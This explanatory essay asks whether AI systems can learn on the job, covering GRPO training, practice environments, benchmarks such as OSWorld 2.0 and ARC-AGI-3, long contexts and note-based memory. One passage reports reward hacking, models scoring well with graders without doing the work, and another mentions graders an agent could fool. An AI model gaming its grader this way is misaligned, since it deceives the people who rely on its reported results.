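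People often solve the problem by reasoning about causes. The clerk saw two invoices for the same amount with different numbers and understood what had happened, without having to compare hundreds of payments. A language model with access to the files could probably do this too, since it already has a lot of knowledge about how invoices work. But neither could find a cause that isn't in the records. If the customer cancelled because a competitor happened to call at the right time, the account manager could study all 20 of her decisions and still not learn why.

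### Checking a result and trying again

A task is verifiable if someone, or a piece of software, can reliably determine whether an attempt succeeded. It is grindable, in Patel's sense, if a learner can make many attempts in parallel, each from the same starting point and under the same conditions. Training on checkable tasks needs both properties, because it relies on many attempts at each task. A task can have one without the other:

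| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a learner repeat it at scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, by running tests | Yes, in a thousand identical copies |
| Buying something online | Yes, at once | Not on the live site |
| Writing an opening paragraph that Patel likes | Only by asking him | Yes |
| Winning a court case | After months or years | No |
| Building a new business | After years, and people may disagree about what counts as success | No |

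In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel used this distinction to explain why AI systems had improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, but a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of such sites for agents to practise on. Patel said in June 2026 that building them took a lot of labour, though he expected coding agents to take over the work. He also gave other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of training data with images. So the example shows that the two properties differ, but not how much of the slow progress came from a lack of grindability.

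A shop's website can be copied because its rules are all in software. Tom Reed, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that nobody can copy a market this way. Buyers and investors reveal their preferences only when they respond to a real offer, he says, so a simulation has nothing to draw on. He adds that programmers left a huge public record of their actual work, whereas fundraisers and negotiators left mostly advice. Better sample efficiency can't make up for this missing data.

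Reed calls part of this a guess, and taken literally the claim is too strong. Companies hold years of emails, call recordings and signed contracts, including records of many real negotiations, but AI developers mostly can't access them. A model could also learn general tactics by bargaining against other models, although that wouldn't teach it what a particular buyer wants.

### Twelve years of negotiations

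Suppose a saleswoman is considering whether to drop the automatic-renewal clause from her standard contract. With the clause, 60% of buyers sign. Without it, 65% would, because nobody likes the clause and some buyers won't accept it. She knows neither figure and can only count signatures. She wants to meet the usual standards of a scientific experiment, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one of this size. For each version of the contract, she needs this many negotiations:

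n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The total is 2,940 negotiations, which would take her nearly 12 years at one per working day, or 250 a year. If she could run 1,000 copies of the negotiation at once and reset them afterwards, she would need three rounds.

The figure depends heavily on the size of the difference. To tell 65% from 45%, she would need only about 93 negotiations with each version, or nine months' work. She might also accept weaker evidence and adopt whichever version was ahead. After about 265 negotiations in total, which would take a little over a year, she would choose correctly four times in five. That is still slow for one clause, and buyers' attitudes may change in the meantime.

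The three rounds also test only simulated buyers. If those buyers mind renewal clauses less than real ones do, the saleswoman will get an answer that is very precise but wrong.

An explanation can save most of this work. The clause loses five buyers in every hundred, or one in eight of those who refuse. Suppose every buyer who refuses gives the true reason. In 60 negotiations, or less than three months, she has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of meeting at least one who says, "We would have signed, but we can't accept automatic renewal." If one does, she has found a cause of lost sales. Counting signatures would take about fifty times as many negotiations, and she would have to suspect the clause before she started.

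She still doesn't know how many sales she loses because of the clause. The buyer may be unusual, or may have wanted a polite way out. Many people who refuse for other reasons say the price was too high. But she can ask the next few buyers about the clause directly. An AI system could do that too, if its employer lets it ask and it can understand the answers.

### How well people learn from poor feedback

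Patel treats people as proof that a worker can learn from scarce and ambiguous experience. Psychologists have found that people can do so only under certain conditions. One of the best-known accounts is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other experts. They reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

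Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet these conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although they couldn't at first explain how. Some of the signs they relied on weren't yet in the medical literature.

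Other professionals don't get such feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise in accountants, test pilots and livestock judges, among others, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. A stockbroker gets quick, numerical feedback every day on whether a share went up, but he learns little from it about picking shares, because any reliable public sign of a rise would already have affected the price.

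Simple formulas often do at least as well as experts when the evidence only weakly predicts the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with formulas' predictions. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too, but they applied weak evidence consistently, which people find hard. Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that the experts were incompetent. The formulas need many similar past cases with recorded outcomes, so they can't replace learning where data is scarce.

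People are also bad at recognising when they haven't learned anything. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how they would do, even after statistics showed that his predictions were almost worthless. He and Amos Tversky later asked experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, to choose sample sizes by intuition, and the experts chose badly. An ordinary saleswoman would probably form a firm opinion of the renewal clause long before she had 2,940 results.

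Some feedback is worse than none because it misleads the learner. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "wicked" when people see no results, or misleading ones. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses always proved correct because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

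Their main example is a personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores, so she never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. If the people she hires also get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a larger sample may not correct this kind of error. This matters for Kokotajlo's proposal to treat all the copies of a model as one learner. Ten thousand copies that all follow the manager's rule would collect ten thousand times as much misleading evidence. To find out whether the rule works, some copies would have to hire people with low scores.

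In some of the work Patel has in mind, people keep jobs for decades while learning little from how their decisions turn out, so an AI system could match them without learning from those results either. In the June 2026 essay, Patel asks what training could give an AI Lyndon Johnson's skill in politics or Elon Musk's in building a rocket company. Both men succeeded where many others with comparable experience failed, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from learning. Learning may still have contributed, since Kahneman and Klein think people can acquire real skill at uncertain activities such as poker and warfare.

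The standard remains high for local rules and preferences that a colleague can correct quickly, such as the forklift rule, which the clerk learned from three edits. Most jobs contain both kinds of work, and Kahneman and Klein think professionals normally have real skill in only some of what they do. Auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. They are good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An AI auditor would have to learn a new client's books about as quickly as a person does, but it might not have to learn much about fraud to match its human colleagues.

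## Training in advance on tasks that can be checked

An AI auditor would need less time with each new client if it arrived already good at learning. The largest AI companies are trying to build such a system by training models, before release, on tasks that software can grade. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes their bet that millions of these tasks, in thousands of practice environments, will teach a model to keep making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. Such a model would not need training on a particular firm's invoices. It would read the files, ask questions, try something, notice its mistakes and adjust, all within one session and without any change to its weights.

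Patel doubts that this will be enough, but he makes a strong case for the labs' approach. Models learn very inefficiently during training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Customers care about how well the model learns within a session, and Patel agrees that this has improved as labs have done more reinforcement learning.

The method is powerful. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned only from questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. Its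 accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer solutions, go back over its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had shown it no examples of this. Labs hope to see similar habits when models do office work.

### How a model learns from a group of attempts

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many later papers on RLVR study or modify. It works like this:

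1. The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the attempt's advantage.
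4. The software adjusts the weights to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of the others less likely. A larger advantage causes a larger change, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.
5. The process starts again with other questions.

In symbols, if attempt i gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

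Suppose a model makes eight attempts to reconcile a set of accounts and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages depend only on how many attempts succeeded:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
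| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model, which is useful if the model found a good method but not if it got lucky. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and that the formula gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a reasoned answer. They count 56% of the problems in a popular mathematics training set as having answers from a limited range, but by their own table, a random guess would be right on only about 1.5% of the problems in the set. The problem is more serious for agents that search for information, because an agent can reach the right answer after several pointless searches, and the formula then reinforces those searches too.

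### When every attempt gets the same score

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the model then learns nothing, even though the grader has worked correctly, and that the usual charts of a training run may not reveal the problem. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the range of questions the model can still learn from shrinks as it improves. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found this in agents learning to use phone apps, where groups with identical scores were common throughout training and tended to become more common.

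Questions that the model never gets right seem to matter most. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points during training and found that the model did worse when more of its questions had only failed attempts (a correlation of −0.86). This is only weak evidence that these questions cause the worse performance, since a weaker model would fail every attempt on more questions anyway.

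Developers deal with this partly by having the model make more attempts at each task. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. They heard that buyers of training tasks want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews variants of the training method that also address the problem. One replaces groups in which every attempt gets the same score, and another uses the model's uncertainty about each word to get some signal from those groups.

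In its basic form, the method can only strengthen something that the model already does occasionally. But success on easier tasks can help the model start to succeed on harder ones. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended including some tasks with a pass rate of zero, since they may become learnable later in the same run.

### Why a single real episode is unusable in this form

The accounts clerk makes one attempt at each month's bills, which gives GRPO a group of one. The group's average equals its only score, so the advantage is zero whether the month went well or badly. The clerk learned a good deal from the refund when she paid a bill twice, but a model trained with GRPO on that single attempt would have learned nothing.

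To get round this, an AI company would have to go back to the morning of the payment and have the model deal with the same invoice, say, 15 more times. R1-Zero's training depended on such repetition. Each update used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each, and the 10,400 updates added up to about 5.3 million attempts at some 208,000 questions.

GRPO compares repeated attempts at the same task so that differences in score come from what the model did. Comparing the clerk's invoice with other invoices wouldn't isolate that effect, because the others may have been easier. GRPO in this form therefore can't learn from a single attempt, but an older method, PPO, can. It trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go and compares the actual result with that estimate. However, the second network needs a lot of experience with similar work before its estimates are useful.

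One kind of real event does fit. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast by having it make several predictions from the same information, waiting for the event, and scoring all of them against what happened. This works because the predictions don't affect the event. The saleswoman with the renewal clause could use this method to get better at predicting which buyers will sign, but it wouldn't show her what they would have done if she had offered a different contract.

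### How companies build practice environments

A model can't attempt the same task over and over in a real workplace, so developers build imitations, called environments. Barber and Denain describe an environment as the actions the model can take and everything that determines their effects, such as files, programs and the state of a simulated website. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In an imitation of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader compares the model's answer with the right one.

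Coding tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk, because programmers have left so much material. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the site GitHub. Its software rebuilds each program as it was before the change and keeps the change only if at least one test fails without it and all the relevant tests pass with it. Fewer than 5% of the changes, 21,336, passed. Another project, SWE-smith, makes tasks by adding bugs to working programs. Because both processes are largely automatic, Kourabi and Patel think the major labs do something similar.

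Office software takes more work. Vendors copy sites such as DoorDash for about $20,000 each, and Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of these. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of the messaging program Slack could cost around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and a lab pays four or five times as much if it wants to be the only customer.

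For work without a simple right answer, vendors hire specialists to write rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, interviewed Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who writes questions from her own cases and grades the answers with a rubric that she and other doctors agreed on. She works through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI labs. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* put the number of Mercor's freelancers at more than 100,000 in October 2026. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports pay of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, more than any doctor would have time to read.

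Spending on environments is large but small beside the cost of computing. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected research computing budget of about $19 billion for 2026. American vendors also sell environments to China. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates these sales at roughly half a billion dollars and identifies at least nine companies selling there.

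Each task also uses computing time. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that this costs $480 per task in each training run, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 if a lab uses the task five times. Mechanize sells expensive environments, so it benefits if labs believe that cheap ones waste money. It attributes the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which would lower the estimates to $120 and $600. Even then, the computing time for a task can easily cost as much as the task itself.

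These prices give some support to Patel's premise that training for each local demand costs too much. Suppose an office with five clerks wanted its own practice environment. A $20,000 copy of its accounting system and 100 tasks at the lowest quoted price of $200 each would cost $40,000 before any training began, and some of the tasks would soon be out of date.

### What carries over to untrained work

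If skills carry over from one kind of work to another, the labs don't need to build a training environment for every workplace. The public evidence suggests that skills carry over best to similar work.

R1-Zero did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as well as in mathematics and coding. But DeepSeek reports that it was limited in writing and open-domain question answering, and that it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within an answer. To fix this, DeepSeek added ordinary examples and a second kind of reward, based on models trained to predict human preferences. The result was R1, the version meant for general use. Since R1 came out in early 2025, developers have trained on far more varied tasks, which suggests that mathematics and code weren't enough.

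A small experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that transfer can be uneven even within mathematics. They trained a model with half a billion weights on one set of mathematics problems. With standard GRPO, its score on a test of similar problems rose from 48.4% to 56.6%, but its score on a test of olympiad problems fell from 10.3% to 7.1%. Its average over eight mathematics tests rose by just 1.2 percentage points. The model is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may well generalise better.

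People in the business also see limits. An environment vendor told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer to other abilities less well than some other tasks do. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months because he thinks language models generalise poorly. Ho says that even after watching an expert do a piece of work well, it is hard to know whether other ways would have gone better or worse, which a grader needs to know. He now sells training data, so both he and the vendor make money if transfer is poor.

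Whether training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones is a separate question. Patel quotes an interview in which Amodei said models may get worse at long contexts because developers train them at one length and serve them at another. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks isn't necessarily enough, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about the length of the text, and a model could plan well but still fail to handle a very long text for technical reasons. Comparing how one model does on short and long versions of the same kind of work gives better evidence.

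### Computer use as a test case

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) allows such a comparison. It is a benchmark of 108 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, whereas the tasks in the original OSWorld took about two minutes.

In one of the new tasks, which would be familiar to the clerk, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement system. It follows a tutorial, finds the right amount among messy receipts, matches an order against email and bank records, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain a contradiction that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, who is simulated by another program.

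In June 2026 the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the long tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the short tasks. GPT-5.5 completed about 13% of the long tasks, though it used less than a fifth as much text as Opus 4.8. The agents could usually click the right buttons and write the necessary code. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. The skills they lacked are close to the general skills that training on checkable tasks is supposed to produce.

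The fall from 83.5% to 20.6% is steep, but it may be smaller than one would expect. If a long task were 48 short ones in a row, and an agent had an independent 83.5% chance of completing each, it would finish the whole sequence about once in 6,000 tries. To finish 20.6% of the time, it would need about a 97% chance on each short task. With a 99% chance, it would finish 62% of the time. Real tasks don't divide up so neatly, and many steps in a long task are easier than a typical short task. But the calculation suggests that some ability carries over from short tasks to long ones, and that a modest improvement in reliability could raise the completion rate a lot.

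Results reported since June should be compared with care. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), published in August, reports 21.2% for Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion weights. This is the developer's own figure, and it is almost the same as Opus 4.8's. OpenAI reports partial scores for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, which can't be compared with the 20.6%. A partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, and the average task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent that does everything right on the expense claim except enter the correct amount might get more than 90% in partial credit, but the task would not count as completed. On partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% and Qwen-CUA-Max 53.3%.

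Even two partial scores may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses 82 of the benchmark's 108 tasks, from an August release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks from a June release but lets its agent type commands directly into the system. The official tests mostly restrict agents to the mouse, keyboard and screen. An employer would care mainly about how many of the 108 tasks an agent fully completes, since somebody has to find and fix whatever is wrong with a 90% finished expense claim.

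### How much more this training can do

Patel expects a shortfall mainly because much valuable work isn't grindable. The labs hope that skill will spread from checkable work to everything else. Patel treats this as an open question, which they could test by raising their spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion. The philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information per unit of computing than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets a correction after every token. In R1-Zero's training, an attempt could at first run to 32,768 tokens, and the check at the end showed only whether the answer was right. That result carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.12 bits on average if the model succeeds once in 64 attempts.

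This gets worse as tasks become more like jobs. A task that takes ten times as long costs about ten times as much to attempt but still gives only one yes-or-no result. But this argument concerns only how much information the model gets, not how useful it is. Learning that a plan for closing the month's accounts failed may help a model more than thousands of corrections to its choice of words. Patel, who made a similar calculation, now thinks the small amount may be an advantage, because the training changes only what affects the result and leaves the model's other abilities alone.

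Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues against expecting progress to suddenly speed up once labs have good environments, because labs had been getting better environments all along and the effect was already part of the trend. Steady progress in AI comes from many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. Redwood still expects better environments to matter a lot, though its argument is sometimes taken as a case against the labs' bet. It calculated that if the trend continued, AI systems would within three years succeed at half of the checkable, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. Few of the clerk's difficulties are checkable and self-contained.

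Rubrics are the main reply to the complaint that most work can't be checked. They extend training to areas such as medicine and presentations, and they also help with groups in which every attempt fails, because one failed slide deck can score three out of ten and another six. *What Broke & Why* recommends graded rewards for this reason. Their drawback is that the formula can magnify tiny differences in score. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if one had succeeded completely and seven had failed. Small random variations in the grading model's scores can therefore cause large training updates in no useful direction.

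A model can also learn to get high scores from the grader without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned graders for mathematics and code for this reason. It did use them in the final stage of training, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees still named reward hacking as a top concern, although models had become better behaved over the previous year. The sums that labs pay for rubrics suggest that the labs find them useful, but it is much less clear how much training on a rubric improves a model's work as judged by a client rather than by the grader.

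The other reply is that AI systems will build the environments themselves, as Patel expects. This has largely happened for code, as SWE-rebench and SWE-smith show. For office work, the results in 2026 were mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that when a language model proposed tasks, the results included unrealistic documents, shallow sequences of unrelated steps, and graders that an agent could fool. In the end, people wrote about 90% of the tasks. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites had too many bugs to be useful. An article in ChinaTalk, published after the release of Astra, argues that a lab may soon be better off asking such a model to make an environment for slides than buying one. An automatically built environment would remove most of the $40,000 from the small office's bill, but the office would still have to supply the local facts.

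Finally, people who doubted this kind of training have often been surprised by how fast benchmark scores rose. The short OSWorld tasks are close to solved, and ARC-AGI-3 arguably is too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games, and the best score recorded by its organiser, ARC Prize, rose from below 1% in March 2026 to above 60% in September. Agents may soon master OSWorld 2.0 as well. If they do, they will have learned to handle an hour or two of complicated office work, including interruptions and missing information. But each task still starts from a prepared desktop and requires nothing learned on the previous one, whereas the clerk's employer expects her to be much better in her sixth month than in her first.

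## Long contexts and written notes

The simplest way to make a model better at a job in its sixth month than in its first, without changing its weights, is to keep one session running the whole time. If a model working as an accounts clerk still had everything it had read, done and been told since its first day in its context window, it could look back at a refund from month four when a suspicious invoice came in. The alternative is to end sessions as usual and carry written notes from one to the next.

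Both approaches rely on in-context learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that a model can learn a new notation or a firm's coding conventions from a handful of examples, often about as efficiently as a person would. It is still unclear how well this works when the examples come from months of work.

### Six months of work in one window

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much text a working day contains. A person might read 30,000 tokens, or about three research papers, and produce another 60,000 by thinking for six hours at the speed of speech. The total rounds up to 100,000 tokens a day. Six months has about 125 working days, so the clerk's experience would come to 12.5 million tokens, about six times the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

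As plain text this is tiny, perhaps 50 megabytes. The difficulty is the data that a model computes from the text. When a model reads a token, each of its layers produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up what came before. The software stores these lists so that the model needn't reread everything each time it produces a token. Take an illustrative model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. Each layer has eight pairs of keys and values, each list is 128 numbers long, and each number takes up two bytes:

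2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

12.5 million tokens × 0.33 MB ≈ 4.1 TB

The model's weights take up 0.14 TB. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, warns that stored attention data can quickly outgrow the weights, and in this example it would do so on the clerk's fifth day. After six months, the data for this one clerk would fill 15 chips with 288 GB of memory each, and the chips would have to read all of it to produce each new token.

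Newer designs need much less. DeepSeek's V3 model stores one compressed record per layer, 576 numbers long, where the example stores 2,048. In other models, most layers look back only a few thousand tokens and a minority keep the whole history. Operators can also store each number in one byte. Applied one after another to the example, these changes have a large effect:

| Design | Stored per token | Stored for 12.5 million tokens |
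|---|---|---|
| Full keys and values in all 80 layers | 328 KB | 4.1 TB |
| Compressed records in all 80 layers | 92 KB | 1.15 TB |
| Compressed records, with the whole history in only 20 layers | 23 KB | 0.29 TB |
| The same, with one byte per number | 12 KB | 0.14 TB |

The combination in the last row would fit on a single chip, but it is hypothetical, and each saving may reduce accuracy. Some designs go further and replace most of the stored data with a running summary of fixed size, which can't keep every detail of a growing history. Even so, Patel's objection that this kind of memory can't scale looks too strong for text, where the obstacle seems to be more price than a permanent barrier.

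Screenshots fill a long context quickly. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, so a million-token context holds about half an hour of them. Six months of eight-hour days would take 1.8 billion tokens, or 21 TB even in the most compact design, so an operator would have to keep far fewer images.

A model can also use a history poorly even when all of it fits in the context window. Epoch AI, writing when Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, noted that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes began behaving erratically long before their windows were full. Users often restarted long chats because the model kept repeating its earlier mistakes.

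Newer models can still answer less accurately when given a long history than when given only the relevant parts. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, with questions about a long series of chats. The model answered 84.0% correctly with the whole history in view, 90.0% when a search program picked out passages for it, and 92.8% with only the passages it needed. On a harder test with many easily confused facts, however, it scored higher with the whole history (39.7%) than with search (34.5%).

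### Learning an unexplained game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out something it hasn't been told, rather than find a fact in old chats. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best score by a leading model was 0.50% in March 2026. It rose to 30.16% with Claude Opus 5 in July and to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September, the latter on the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare developers.

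On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The 37-point difference therefore came from the harness, the software around the model. When a model seems unable to learn, the fault may sometimes be in its harness.

The scores are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a new environment within a session. They also show how quickly that ability improved, although the improvement came from developers training new models. Some of it may reflect practice on similar games.

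Office work is harder in ways that the games don't test. A game responds to every move immediately, but the clerk didn't find out about her double payment for about three months. The player can forget everything when the game ends, and the rules stay the same throughout, whereas an office supervisor may change them partway through a task because of a dispute with a supplier.

### Byrnes's case for changing the weights

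Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that no context window, however long, can replace changes to the weights. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, in which each idea rests on earlier ones. His example of building knowledge is how a person changes over 20 years in a career. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years.

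Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books or develop the ideas further.

His reason is that a model passes every token through a fixed number of layers, 80 in the example above, and each layer builds on the ones before it. A late layer can't send its results back to an early layer, except through the words that the model writes. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks the model would have to work through all of these steps again, within its 80 layers, for every token it produced. A student with the same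 textbooks changes her brain as she reads, so a sentence she couldn't understand in the first week may be easy by the fifth.

One commenter on the essay replied that a model can get around the limit by writing explanations for itself. For example, once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation, and the keys and values stored for that text are available to every later token. They would then work much like changed weights. Developers could use reinforcement learning to reward explanations that the model's own early layers can process quickly. The commenter accepted that current models are bad at this and that training them to do it might be very inefficient.

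Byrnes answered that the explanation is just another page of the textbook, which the model must understand from scratch like every other page. Text is a narrow channel, since a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 17 bits, while each layer of the model works with thousands of numbers. But a model can write many tokens, and Byrnes has no proof that they wouldn't help.

Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote in March 2026, so he cites the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on pretraining data each year, and models' failures in unusual private codebases with many interrelated parts. Both observations also fit the milder view that models can learn new concepts from context, but poorly. The later ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show which view is right, because the games combine simple ideas that models already have, such as objects and movement.

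Byrnes's argument matters less for most office work than it seems to. He doesn't count new combinations of familiar ideas as learning. He believes that somebody who had read 2 billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. Nearly everything the clerk picked up in her first six months is a new combination of familiar ideas. The forklift rule, for example, combines repairs, equipment and the life of a machine, all of which a model has already learned about in training. His argument casts more doubt on automating jobs in which people develop ideas that exist nowhere else, such as opening up a new field of mathematics or, perhaps, maintaining a company's undocumented 30-year-old software.

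### How an agent learns from notes

Written notes avoid most of the storage problem, because the agent reads only what it needs. An agent doing the clerk's job might learn from the refund like this:

1. **Reflect.** The agent compares the two payments and works out that the supplier reissued an invoice under a new number.
2. **Write.** It puts the lesson into words: when a new invoice matches an old one in supplier and amount, check for a reissue before paying.
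3. **Store.** The harness saves the rule, perhaps merging it with an older one on the same subject.
4. **Retrieve.** Months later another invoice comes in, and the agent searches its notes for rules that might bear on it.
5. **Apply.** The agent reads the rule, recognises that it fits and checks the old payments.

A mistake at any step can keep the agent from using the lesson. If each of the five steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the agent would act on only 59% of its lessons.

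### The same 97 customers, four times over

*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) tested all five steps with simulated bank customers. Each of its 97 tasks is a conversation in which another language model plays a customer with a request. The agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. Software then compares the database with the correct result.

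The agent ran on Mistral Large, a model that companies can download and run themselves. It attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, finishing the first attempt at every task before starting any second attempts. One version of the agent kept nothing between attempts. A second was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. A third was also given, after each failure, the full list of actions it should have taken. The second and third versions then wrote rules about what to do or avoid in a given situation. All three could search the policy documents.

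| Result with Mistral Large | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success over four attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved on the first attempt | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Tasks solved on the fourth attempt | About 6 | 14 | 23 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Solved among the 84 tasks that the agent without notes never solved | – | 5 | 22 |

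The average success rate was therefore 1.6 times the baseline with verdicts and 2.6 times with corrections. These averages understate the effect of the notes, because they include first attempts, when the agent had no notes on the task. By the fourth attempt, the agent with corrections solved nearly four times as many tasks as the one without notes. The benefit of verdicts alone is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. That is unsurprising, because after a failure, an agent given only a verdict could note what to avoid but not what it should have done.

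Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. Its average rose from 24.8% without notes to 39.7%, and it solved 48 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt. The study didn't test this model with verdicts alone.

These are good results for a method that needs no training, but the feedback was much better than most workers get. The software's verdicts and corrections were never wrong, late or missing. The corrections also listed every step, so they were more like demonstrations than a supervisor's remarks.

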